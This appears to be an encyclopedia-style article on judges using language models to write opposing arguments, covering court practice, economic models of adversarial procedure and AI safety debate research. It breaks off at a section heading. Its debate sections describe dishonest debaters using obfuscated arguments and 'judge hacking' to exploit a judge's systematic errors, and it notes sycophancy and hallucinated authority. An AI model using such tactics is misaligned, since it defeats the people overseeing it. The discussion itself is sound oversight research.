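# Opposing arguments written by language models as an aid to judges and other adjudicators

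## What the practice is and what it is meant to do

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write prose in response to an instruction, called a prompt. It can argue either side of most questions fluently. Some judges and legal scholars have suggested that a person deciding a dispute ask a model for the strongest case for each side, read both, and then make up his or her own mind. The two cases are called paired arguments. The suggestion is mainly about judges, but it fits any adjudicator, meaning a person with authority to decide a disputed question, such as an arbitrator, a tribunal member or a policy official.

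Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, suggests that an appellate judge ask a model for the strongest argument in support of the trial court's ruling, then tell it to take the opposite position and give the best counterargument. Scott Schlegel sits on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, and his guide, published in September 2025, divides the work into ten phases. In the first, the judge and staff work without AI. They read the briefs and the record, identify the errors that the appellant alleges, do preliminary research, and consider whether the case suits AI. In the second, the model writes a neutral bench memo, which sets out the facts, issues and arguments without a conclusion. The judge requests the opposing arguments in the third phase, along with other analysis, such as which facts one party emphasises and the other ignores. Staff then record the model's mistakes (phase four).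 The model starts drafting only after the court has settled on a position (five). It then adjusts the tone (six) and searches the draft for overstatement and doubtful citations (seven), and people check every citation and factual assertion (eight). The last two phases are a monthly review and a shared library of prompts.

Schlegel calls the third phase an "AI alignment test", and its stated goal is to find out whether the model has understood the case, not which side is better. A judge who reads the answers still receives the strongest case for each side, so the framework is a fair example of the practice, though not evidence that the practice helps. *The Order of Work* comes somewhat closer to treating the arguments as an aid. It describes court software that stays locked until a law clerk or staff member certifies an initial reading of the case, then lays out the competing arguments, and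 unlocks its drafting tools only after the judge has set a direction.

Richard Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that judges who ask a model for the strongest versions of competing views, especially before they make up their minds, may deliberate better and may find that a case is harder than it looked. He also expects many judges to decide quickly instead and leave the model to write up the result. Guidance for judges varies. Ball and Liberato's *Chambers Guidance* lists brainstorming counterarguments as a suitable use, while *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, by Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025), leaves opposing arguments out of its list of potential uses, although Schlegel co-wrote it. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a Westlaw research tool already marketed as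 producing, within minutes, a memo with arguments on both sides and cases for each.

### How paired arguments differ from other aids

A neutral summary presents the dispute as the parties argued it, so it does not show the adjudicator how strong each side's case could have been. If a lawyer made a strong point badly, or missed it, a faithful summary will repeat the weak version or omit the point. A neutral summary also addresses only the question asked. Schlegel's *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment* describes a careful neutral memo that missed that a case was moot. Paired arguments can fix the first problem, but they do not obviously fix the second, because two advocates arguing the merits may both overlook whether the court should reach the merits at all.

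An adjudicator given a single recommendation sees one answer and the reasons for it, but not how close the call was or what the losing side would have replied. Dixon and colleagues warn against trusting the output without checking it, which they call anchoring or automation bias, and against accepting it because it matches what the reader already believes.

A critique of the judge's own draft, like Schlegel's seventh phase, exposes weak links in reasoning the judge has already adopted. It comes late, and it does not build the rival case from the ground up. Judges sometimes abandon an opinion because they cannot make its reasoning work in writing. Re expects that to happen less often once a model can produce a plausible opinion for any result, including a weak one. He proposes something between a critique and paired arguments. An independently validated tool would write a dissent to every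 judicial opinion, and the court would see it before deciding. He compares this to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making a candidate a saint.

A system that writes paired arguments is closer than it looks to one that decides the case and leaves the adjudicator with an outcome and perhaps an opinion to read. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) imagines software that writes a separate opinion for each possible result, so that the judge can adopt whichever one is persuasive. He then imagines a version that estimates which opinion is the most persuasive and gives the judge only that one, and from there he argues for letting the software rule. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who has consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of words, said at a panel reported by Harvard Law School, however, that judges should not ask a model for the answer to the case itself.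 Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, gave the same panel an empirical reason for caution. In more than 800,000 queries about the meaning of legal texts, she found that models changed their answers over a few months, and also when she added an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour in the world.

Her second finding is an example of framing, a choice of wording, question or emphasis that shifts a decision without adding relevant information. Paired arguments are also subject to framing, because the adjudicator still has to word the question, and wording that favours one side may produce one good argument and one weak one.

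Paired arguments also hide, more than any of the other aids, how far the model had to stretch to make its case. A human advocate with a hopeless case may concede points or settle, but a model told to argue for one side (an advocate model) will usually write confidently whatever the merits, which makes the two sides look evenly matched. Its argument may rest on hallucinated authority, meaning a case, quotation or statute that does not exist or does not say what the model claims, or on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view or premise its user has expressed. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a model play the government's lawyer in a case about TikTok. One question contained an invented holding, and the model accepted it and reasoned from it. A judge writing in Law360's *Judges On AI* classes any task as high-risk if the judge knows little about the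 area, because misleading output is then hard to spot, even though an adjudicator would most want help in those areas.

The model may also come up with a good argument that neither party made. This is in tension with the legal principle of party presentation, under which the parties, not the court, choose the issues and arguments to be decided.

### Adversarial procedure and AI debate

The idea has two sources, and neither fits it exactly. The older one is adversarial procedure, in which each party finds and presents its own evidence and arguments and the judge mostly listens. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the inquiry. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes an influential theory that the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker put forward in 1978. They argued that disputes over scientific fact belong in an inquisitorial process,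 where a central decision-maker controls the evidence. They reserved adversarial trials for legal cases, which they saw as conflicts of interest in which a just division matters more than the truth. Sevier doubts that all legal cases are of that kind. In his experiments, members of the public regarded a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth. They also associated inquisitorial procedure with accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair process. The experiments measured what people believe, not which procedure gets more cases right.

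Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, trace a similar division in the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Modern lawyers treat a hearing as something owed to each party. In its classical form, the maxim also meant that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. Only this second reason can support the use of paired arguments. When a model writes both sides, nobody has been heard, and no one with a stake in the outcome has looked for evidence. Re observes that a judge who commissions the arguments is behaving a little like an inquisitorial judge.

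The newer source is AI safety research. People who supervise an AI system may have to assess answers that they cannot check, because the system knows more than they do. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two advocates, often copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers, usually over several turns, and a judge picks one. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A judge who could not solve the problem might still follow the argument to one small point that he or she can verify, and theorists have proved versions of this for idealised judges and debaters. The judge may be a person or a language model, called a judge model.

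Schlegel's two prompts produce one statement for each side but no replies, which are the part of debate that is supposed to catch falsehoods. Suttle and Lillis point out that an adjudicator has to decide the question itself, while the judge of a debating contest decides who argued better. An adjudicator can find one side's argument more impressive and still rule for the other.

### Three meanings of "the stronger position"

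Whether paired arguments help someone find the stronger position depends on what "stronger" means. It can mean correct, better supported by the available evidence and law, or more persuasively argued.

Sevier opens with a 1959 Michigan case in which Mary Churukian, driving home on a misty night, collided with another car at an intersection. She remembered stopping at a blinking red light. Whether she stopped has a correct answer, even if nobody can now recover it. If she did stop, and her testimony is the only evidence, the record supports the truth, though only weakly. The defence asked her how fast she had been driving, whether she had drunk alcohol and how much she had slept. Questions like these could make the opposite account more persuasive without showing that she ran the light. If she instead honestly misremembered stopping, the better supported answer would be false.

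Legal questions raise a different difficulty. Newsom had to consider whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and the dictionaries did not settle it. One reading may have more support in usage, precedent and the purpose of the document, but legal philosophers disagree about whether it is also *correct* in some further sense. Policy questions add a third difficulty because they combine facts with value judgments. An official deciding whether to close a street outside a school can ask how many injuries the closure would prevent, and later counts may show who was right. But no count will establish how much inconvenience to residents an avoided injury is worth, and one parent's story may sway the official more than ten years of accident figures. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a "science court" to settle the factual part of such disputes away from politics. Sevier reports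 that critics at a public hearing in 1976 doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the facts from the value judgments.

Volokh would drop the distinction for questions of law. He argues that observers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, so a reader of an opinion can only ask whether it persuaded him or her that the result is right. He would have retired judges, who have spent decades resisting manipulation, do the evaluating. He treats fact-finding separately. His argument has some force, since no one can check a legal answer without using judgment. But it assumes that experienced readers respond to an argument's merit rather than the writer's skill, which is what is in doubt. Re points out that his own optimistic scenario makes a similar assumption, that the best possible arguments on both sides will reveal the true state of the law. Those arguments might instead leave different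 readers equally confident of opposite answers, or lead each reader to favor whichever argument came first or last. The second possibility is an order effect, a change in the decision caused only by which side the adjudicator reads first.

Researchers can test such worries directly when a question has a ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer, by counting how often people reach it. Hard questions, meaning those on which competent experts disagree, have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis collect hard questions by taking appeals in which at least one judge dissented. This is a sensible proxy, though it will miss hard cases that were decided unanimously, and a majority vote does not make the court's answer ground truth.

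Suttle and Lillis instead measure persuadability, which is how far a decision depends on who argued each side when the merits are held constant. If a stronger advocate can change the result on the same facts and law, something other than the merits is affecting the decision. But a bad adjudicator can still have a persuadability of zero, for example by always ruling for the government. Suttle and Lillis want a judge who is open to argument but not controlled by it, and no single number measures that.

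### What a benefit has to be measured against

Suppose adjudicators decide 60 of 100 test questions correctly without help and 70 with paired arguments. The gain might come from the opposition between the two arguments, the extra information in them, or the extra time spent on each question. Comparing the arguments with a neutral memo of the same length, containing the same facts and authorities, separates the effect of opposition from the other two. If adjudicators who read the memo also get 70 right, the opposition does not explain the gain.

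A one-sided memo is another basis for comparison, since adjudicators get one when a model recommends a result or when they ask for only one argument. AI debate research usually makes this kind of comparison, using a procedure called consultancy in which one advocate argues an assigned answer to the judge. Because the assigned answer may be wrong, consultancy can make the judge's decisions much worse, and a procedure that beats it may still be no better than giving the judge no aid. Anyone who claims that paired arguments help should therefore specify what they outperform: no aid, a neutral memo or a one-sided memo.

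In court, a judge with "no aid" still has the two parties' briefs. If able lawyers wrote both, a model's pair of arguments has to improve on ones that are already good. There is more room for improvement when one party has no lawyer or a weak one, and Re expects AI to help most in such cases. An experiment that pools the two situations could miss a benefit that occurs in only one of them.

The choice of test questions matters as much. Re fears that skilled writing for the weaker side will make easy cases look close. An experiment with only difficult questions could not detect that harm. Neither could one that reported only the average, because ten decisions that changed from wrong to right would cancel out ten that changed from right to wrong.

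## Formal models of competing advocates

Economists have asked since the 1980s whether a decision-maker can learn the truth by listening to two parties who each want to win. They often conclude that the decision-maker can, but their reasons rely on litigants knowing things the court does not, paying to find evidence, and gaining or losing by the result. A language model that writes both sides of a dispute works from the same record for each, uses about the same resources for each brief, and has no stake in the outcome. An economic result therefore applies to paired arguments only to the extent that it does not depend on those features of litigants.

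### Parties who hold provable facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can verify anything they report. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes their example of a seller who can prove that a product meets one standard but does not mention a stricter one that it fails. A buyer who knows about the stricter standard and knows what the seller wants will infer from the silence that the product does not meet it. A buyer who has never heard of the stricter standard needs someone else to bring it up, and a competitor of the seller has an incentive to do so. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication,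 because any relevant fact that hurts one party helps the other, who will disclose it.

Some of this still holds when a language model writes both sides. Most of the important facts in the record will help one side or the other, so mentioning them will serve the instructions of one of two opposing advocate models. The models oppose each other because of their prompts, not because they have interests at stake, but that may not matter if they follow the prompts. The bigger limitation is that they can disclose only what is in the record, in their training or in sources they can search. If a party has a damaging email that nobody has produced, no advocate model will reveal it. The theorem also assumes that nobody can lie, so it does not apply until somebody has checked the authorities that the language model cites. It lets each party disclose as much as it likes, but an adjudicator may well ask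 for only a page or the best three points.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two parties. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even though he assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn from a party's failure to prove something.

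Suppose that 80% of contractors who finish a job on time have a signed certificate, and that none who finish late have one. If an arbitrator starts at even odds and the contractor produces no certificate, the probability that the job was on time falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, draws the same inference against any party who could easily have obtained favourable evidence and did not present it.

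An advocate model arguing for the contractor has no access to the contractor's files. It omits the certificate because the record does not contain one, and it will probably write several fluent paragraphs about something else. The arbitrator could already draw the inference from what the contractor filed, and the model's brief adds nothing to it. An omission is informative in a narrower case. If a system has searched a complete database of appellate decisions and found no authority for a proposition, there may well be none, but the adjudicator could have obtained that search result without commissioning an argument.

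A party's decision to testify can itself carry information. Emons and Fluet (2009) analysed a dispute in which the parties can misrepresent evidence, but only at a cost. In equilibrium, the parties never both testify. One party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. An adjudicator who commissions paired arguments always hears from both sides, and so can't learn anything from who chose to speak.

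### What it costs to make a case

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) reaches an even more optimistic result than Milgrom and Roberts, but one that depends heavily on the cost of producing evidence. A number *p* between 0 and 1 represents how liable the defendant really is. Producing evidence is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and every toss costs the same. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails. The jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample, and it starts out biased, as if it had already seen some tosses. It still arrives at the true value of *p*, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

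A simplified version, with smooth quantities in place of single tosses, shows why. If a toss costs *c*, then a head costs the plaintiff *c*/*p* on average and a tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*). Let *h* be the number of heads in the jury's mind, including those from its initial bias, let *t* be the number of tails, and let *S* be the sum at stake. The jury estimates *p* as *h*/(*h* + *t*) and awards that fraction of *S*. Each side keeps adding evidence until one more piece would cost as much as it gains:

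- for the plaintiff, *St*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/*p*
- for the defendant, *Sh*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*)

Dividing the defendant's equation by the plaintiff's gives *h*/*t* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate is exactly *p*. In an example with *p* = 0.6 and a sum at stake worth 125 tosses, the jury begins as if it had seen six heads and two tails, which is 75% in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff adds 12 heads and the defendant adds 10 tails, so the jury ends up with 18 heads out of 30, or 60%. The jury's initial bias disappears because the favoured party had less reason to spend money.

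The truth comes out because evidence for it is easier to get. In the example, the plaintiff needs about 1.7 tosses on average to get a head, while the defendant needs 2.5 to get a tail. Posner thinks that in litigation generally, the party with the objectively stronger case can usually get favourable evidence at lower cost, so competition tends to favour whoever would win in an error-free world. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a theory of regulation on a similar idea, that the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party actually behaved.

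If a language model produces the points for both sides, and each point costs the same amount *k* whichever side it supports, the two conditions become *St*/(*h* + *t*)² = *k* and *Sh*/(*h* + *t*)² = *k*. Then *h* equals *t*, and the jury's estimate is one half whatever the true value of *p*, so the jury cannot distinguish a defendant who is 90% liable from one who is 10% liable. Strictly speaking, an advocate model has no *S* to maximise, and the prompt determines when it stops, but a prompt for two briefs of equal length has the same effect.

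That is probably too pessimistic a description of real briefs. A language model may need fewer attempts to find a good argument for the right side, or its argument for the wrong side may be visibly worse at the same length. In that case, the quality of the arguments would indicate which side is right even though their quantity no longer does, but the adjudicator would have to be able to recognize the difference in quality. Froeb and Kobayashi's result is attractive in large part because their naive jury does not have to assess quality at all.

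Their result also depends on the kind of bias the jury has. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, accept that the initial bias disappears when both sides are spending, but find that strong jury priors tend to worsen the quality of the cases filed. According to Botelho, they also tried a bias that multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it, and this kind did not disappear. Suppose a jury with no prior leaning counts each of the plaintiff's points twice. The same calculation as before gives final odds of 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is 75% for the plaintiff when *p* is 0.6. Longer briefs will not correct this kind of bias in an adjudicator who reads one side's arguments more generously throughout.

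Equal costs do have an advantage, because unequal costs can bias the outcome of a trial. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, model litigants who sample evidence, such as the opinions of expert witnesses, and present only the best they find. The court treats the two submissions symmetrically, but the outcome can still be biased. It favours the party with the lower search costs, which is likely to be the manufacturer in a product liability case. It also favours defendants when a trial decides liability first and damages later. At the first stage, the defendant stands to lose the award plus the cost of the second stage, while the plaintiff stands to gain the award minus that cost, so the defendant searches harder.

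A language model that writes both sides has neither problem. It therefore removes the misleading effect of the parties' wealth, but also a useful signal, the relative cost of arguing for the truth. This tradeoff is plausibly good for a tenant without a lawyer who faces a well-funded landlord, and bad when two competent firms have already filed briefs. Daughety and Reinganum identify another bias that might persist. If high estimates of damages are rare, a plaintiff who samples only a few experts is unlikely to find one. An advocate model could similarly miss good arguments for its side if they are scarce in the material it draws on.

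They also explain why a court cannot simply correct for selective evidence. The court does not know what the parties left out, how long they searched or why they stopped. An adjudicator who runs the language model can know some of this, because he or she can control its work in ways that no court can control a litigant's lawyer. The adjudicator can fix the number of drafts for each side, keep the discarded ones, and ask for every relevant authority before asking for the best.

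Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, instead study how to motivate people to search properly for evidence. In their theory, nobody can observe how much effort an investigator puts into searching, and his pay can depend only on the final decision. If a single neutral investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, the decision is about the same as if he had found nothing, so it is hard to reward him for finding both. Two advocates are easier to motivate because each gains when his or her own cause wins.

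This is a good argument for having two lawyers, but it gives little support for having a language model write paired arguments. Nobody pays a language model according to the judgment, and it does not reduce its effort to save itself trouble, as the theory assumes an advocate would. Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning therefore does not imply that two partisan briefs from a language model will contain more information than a single neutral memo based on an equally long search. Separate advocates might still do better if a language model told to be neutral settles on a view early and stops looking for contrary material, but experiments on language models would have to establish that. Developers can, however, give a model something like a stake by rewarding it in training when it wins debates.

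### What the best points leave out

Selecting which points to present causes problems even when every point is true. Posner uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. In his example, the odds that X shot Y start at 1 to 2. A bystander testifies that he saw the shooting, and this testimony is eight times as likely if X did it as if he didn't, so the odds rise to 4 to 1.

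Suppose a dispute between A and B depends on ten independent items of evidence. Each item favours A with probability 0.6 if A is right and 0.4 if B is right. An item for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 1.5, and an item for B divides them by 1.5. Suppose seven items favour A and three favour B, and an adjudicator who starts at even odds sees all ten. The three items for B cancel three of those for A, leaving four that each multiply the odds by 1.5. The final odds are about 5.06 to 1 for A, a probability of 83.5%.

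If each side presents only its best three items, the adjudicator sees three for A and three for B. Both sides have three items to present whenever the split is between 7 to 3 and 3 to 7, which happens about 82% of the time whether A or B is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the adjudicator's probability that A is right stays at 50%. Every item was genuine and neither side misled anyone, but the pair of arguments contained no information about who was right.

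In the remaining 18% of cases, one side runs out of items. If B can find no more than two, the probability that A is right rises to about 93%. An advocate model that has run out of good points may pad its list with a weak point or a hallucinated authority, and an adjudicator who doesn't notice will lose this signal too.

A larger quota solves the problem in this example. If each side may present up to five items, B can present only three. An adjudicator who knows that there are ten items in total can work out that the remaining two favour A, and returns to 83.5% confidence in A. Asking an advocate model for everything that supports its side may therefore be much more informative than asking for its best points, though it gives the adjudicator more to read. The example assumes that all items are equally strong. In a real dispute, A's best three might be plainly better than B's, and a competent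 reader would learn something from that.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treated the same choice as a statistical problem. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable evidence that each party produces. Their inquisitorial court uses the average of a neutral sample. Neither is always better, because the parties are better informed but the inquisitor is neutral. When one language model writes both sides, there are no better-informed parties. On this analysis, an estimate based on extremes is then hard to prefer to an average, unless opposition helps in some way that the theory leaves out.

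### Competing readings of known evidence

In most appeals the evidence is already in the record and the parties disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses this situation. Its model is probably the closest of the economic theories to paired arguments, because it involves no private facts and no search costs. A plaintiff and a defendant each propose an interpretation of the same evidence, and each interpretation implies a level of damages. The court tries to choose the interpretation that fits the evidence better.

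If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both parties end up proposing the best one available. If either shaded its interpretation in its own favour, the other would win with something slightly more plausible. These incentives change if the court makes mistakes. In the formula used by Froeb and colleagues, the plaintiff wins with probability *L*ₚ^λ/(*L*ₚ^λ + *L*ᵈ^λ), where *L*ₚ and *L*ᵈ measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. If the plaintiff's interpretation fits four times as well, the plaintiff wins 94% of the time when λ is 2, 80% when it is 1, 67% when it is 0.5, and half the time when it is 0. As a rough guide to human limits, they cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that a shift from even odds to about 5 to 4 is roughly the smallest change people can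 perceive in their own degree of belief.

Both parties have an incentive to exaggerate when the court is fallible, because the less plausible claim sometimes wins and is worth more when it does. When one party has more to gain from exaggerating, decisions are biased toward the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing the two claims, or as evidence accumulates.

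A language model does not weigh the size of a win against the chance of winning unless its prompt requires it. "The strongest case for the plaintiff" could mean the interpretation that a court is most likely to accept, or the one that would give the plaintiff the most if accepted. An adjudicator who asks for the most defensible version of each position might avoid some of the exaggeration. Human litigants sometimes have a reason to moderate their claims, and Botelho suggests that they may even benefit from revealing unfavourable information if they expect the court to discount one-sided reports. An advocate model lacks this incentive. The problem is presumably smaller for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to affirm a ruling, because a more extreme interpretation gains nothing.

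### Debate as a game

Rebuttal plays little part in any of these theories, but it is central to AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In their version, each agent begins by stating an answer, the exchange has a fixed number of turns, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The agent for Alaska objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the agent for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person no longer has to compare two entire holidays, only to look up how long an expedited passport takes.

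Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose which part to attack and needs to find only one that fails. If the claim is true, a debater who wants to win does best by being honest. The claim is a conjecture that they did not prove.

Their theorem comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge in the theorem is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a single helper can give this judge a proof, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP. One such problem is whether a large sudoku has a solution, since the helper can fill in the grid and the judge can check it. With two opposing debaters who both play perfectly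 and a polynomial number of turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE to be far larger than NP.

A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts ten moves, with ten options at each move. The judge can't examine all ten billion possible games, but can have the debater who answered "yes" play first against the one who answered "no". If "yes" is correct, a perfect first player wins whatever the other does. If "no" is correct, a perfect second player can prevent that win. The judge therefore only has to look at the final position of one game.

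The theorem makes demanding assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. The judge must assess the final step without error, and the question must have a definite answer. Many legal questions have no final step that a judge could assess this way. Two lawyers arguing about whether a delay was reasonable can take many turns and end on a point as debatable as the one they started with. The theorem fits better with disputes that depend on a date, a page of the record or the exact words of a precedent.

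The theorem also depends on the advocates taking turns to reply to each other. Without replies, the adjudicator has to find the weak point in each argument, which the theorem assumes the opponent will do.

### Arguments too long to refute, and judges with predictable faults

Much of the later work on debate has been theoretical, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). One strand replaces the perfect debaters with ones that have limited computing power, which makes the claim about lying harder to defend.

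A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither debater knows where the mistake is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after trying out debates between people, and called it obfuscated arguments. For example, an expert might divide a claimant's lost profits into 100 plausible small estimates that add up to more than the entire market. The opponent is sure that one of the estimates is badly wrong but can give each only a 1% chance of being that one, so whichever the opponent attacks will probably hold up.

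The judge then has no good rule to follow. If the judge accepts an argument until somebody finds the flaw, the dishonest expert wins. If the judge distrusts every long argument, honest debaters cannot establish some true conclusions, because those conclusions need long arguments. In this example the opponent could point to the size of the market, and a sensible judge would listen. The difficulty is worst when there is no such shortcut. Refuting a lie then takes far more work than telling it, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

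In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and does not have to say which is false. The prover then picks one and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something the judge can check.

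In the lost-profits case, the estimator could give each of the 100 estimates a 99% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. To defend the total, the expert would have to show that some particular estimate deserves more than 99%, and an expert who does not know where the mistake is cannot reliably do that. But the same calculation would also lower confidence in an honest argument with 100 indispensable steps. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not change the conclusion. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. Legal arguments that rest on several independent grounds may satisfy the assumption, while a long chain of inferences from circumstantial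 evidence may not.

All of this still assumes that the judge gets the final step right. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues examined that assumption in 2026 and found, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. A debater can learn that a judge always trusts precise figures, or always distrusts a certain kind of witness, and steer every debate toward that habit. Researchers call this judge hacking. Occasional random errors do not allow it, because a debater cannot plan around them.

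The standard argument for juries is Condorcet's theorem. Posner lists its conditions: each juror judges independently, each is more likely than not to be right, and the majority decides. With twelve jurors who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of seven or more is wrong about 16% of the time. If an argument exploits a weakness that most of the jurors share, so that each is right only 40% of the time, such a majority is wrong about 67% of the time, and adding similar jurors makes a wrong majority more likely. Diversity helps only if the jurors have different weaknesses. Three appellate judges with much the same training, reading the same pair of briefs from the same language model, may not be diverse enough. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a weighted vote improved the accuracy of human judges, but no arrangement of several judge models produced a significant gain.

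### Re's two forecasts

Re made two opposite forecasts for the courts without using mathematics, and formal models help show what each assumes. In one, which he calls a "perfect adversarial system", anyone can have the most persuasive possible brief for any position, and a court could appoint an AI tool for a party who lacks one. Differences in money and talent no longer matter. The parties use AI to point out the biases in each other's AI-written briefs, and everyone can see which view is stronger.

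In the other forecast, which he considers at least as likely, persuasive legal writing becomes so common that it is no longer informative. Readers know that a judge could have obtained an equally impressive opinion for the opposite result. They stop reading the reasons and go by who wrote the opinion, who voted for it, which interest groups like it and what trusted commentators expect it to do. Re attributes this to persuasive legal writing no longer being scarce. Training lawyers and preparing arguments takes time and money, which protects clear law by making it expensive to litigate against. His point is close to the cost difference on which Froeb and Kobayashi's theory depends, and he reaches much the same result when that difference disappears.

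The optimistic forecast depends on an adjudicator who can reliably tell the better interpretation from the worse one, like the perfect court in Froeb and colleagues' analysis. It is also more likely to hold if each side presents everything it has, somebody checks the authorities, and each side can answer the other. The pessimistic forecast becomes more likely when the adjudicator reads two short selections of the best points, equally easy to produce and equally polished, with no replies. Better language models could favor either forecast. They could sharpen refutations, which would help the adjudicator distinguish the two cases, or they could make a poor interpretation sound as good as a sound one, which would in effect lower λ.

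Whether two equally persuasive briefs mislead an adjudicator also depends on how close the case is. Re mentions a well-known hypothesis that contested cases, particularly on appeal, may almost always be toss-ups, because the parties would have settled the clear ones. If that is right, two equally persuasive briefs give an accurate picture of most appeals. In the easy cases that Re fears will come to look close, the same briefs would be misleading, and an adjudicator who read nothing else could not tell an easy case from a close one.

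## Experiments on opposing arguments without AI

Psychologists and economists were testing opposing arguments on people half a century before language models could write them. Few of their experiments compare whole procedures. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier ones that compared adversarial with inquisitorial fact-finding, and two of those came from overlapping teams. Research on devil's advocates, on people who question their own beliefs and on the biases of sitting judges fills part of the gap. None of this research used machine-written arguments, so for each result it matters whether the effect came from the words that reached the decision-maker or from the people who produced them.

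### One presenter or two

In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked whether adversarial presentation protects decision-makers from their own expectations. College students decided whether a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. Some students first heard a series of cases in which similar violence was mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. All the students then heard 50 short statements of fact about the man's case, half favourable to him and half unfavourable. Either one person read out all 50, or a prosecutor and a defender read out 25 each.

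Students who had not been led to expect guilt reached about the same verdicts whether or not they heard a single presenter. Those who had been led to expect guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard a single presenter. The gap was widest halfway through, when some of them had heard one presenter read only the statements against the defendant.

The facts were identical, so the experiment separates the effect of opposition from the effect of extra information. A comparison between paired arguments and a neutral memo with the same facts would do the same. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book in 1977, thought that listeners might discount what partisans say because they expect a slant, but listen less critically to a single presenter because they assume the presenter is balanced. If so, the benefit depends on the reader seeing two partisans. An adjudicator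 who gets both arguments from the same software may treat it as a single, balanced presenter. Putting each argument in a separate document, clearly labelled as advocacy, might help, though that is a guess.

Damaska objected in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that the students did not weigh evidence. They took the statements as true and applied a legal standard to them, which is closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing witnesses. This makes the experiment less informative about trials but more informative about paired arguments, which also arrive after the evidence is in. His more damaging objection is that the experiment had no independent standard of a correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. If most violence of this kind is unlawful, the expectation is also a kind of evidence, and a procedure that weakens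 it does not necessarily improve accuracy.

In the experiment, whichever side spoke last also had more influence. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found an opposing tendency. Most of their mock jurors, who received the evidence piece by piece, distorted new evidence to favor the verdict they already leaned toward. Newswise reported that 75% of students and 85% of 148 prospective jurors from a Wisconsin courthouse did this, and that the distortion grew as people became more confident. An adjudicator might therefore interpret the second brief to fit a leaning formed from the first, but also give the second extra weight because it came last. These studies do not show which tendency would be stronger with two written briefs. On a panel, half the members could read the briefs in the opposite order.

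### What advocates dig up and what they leave out

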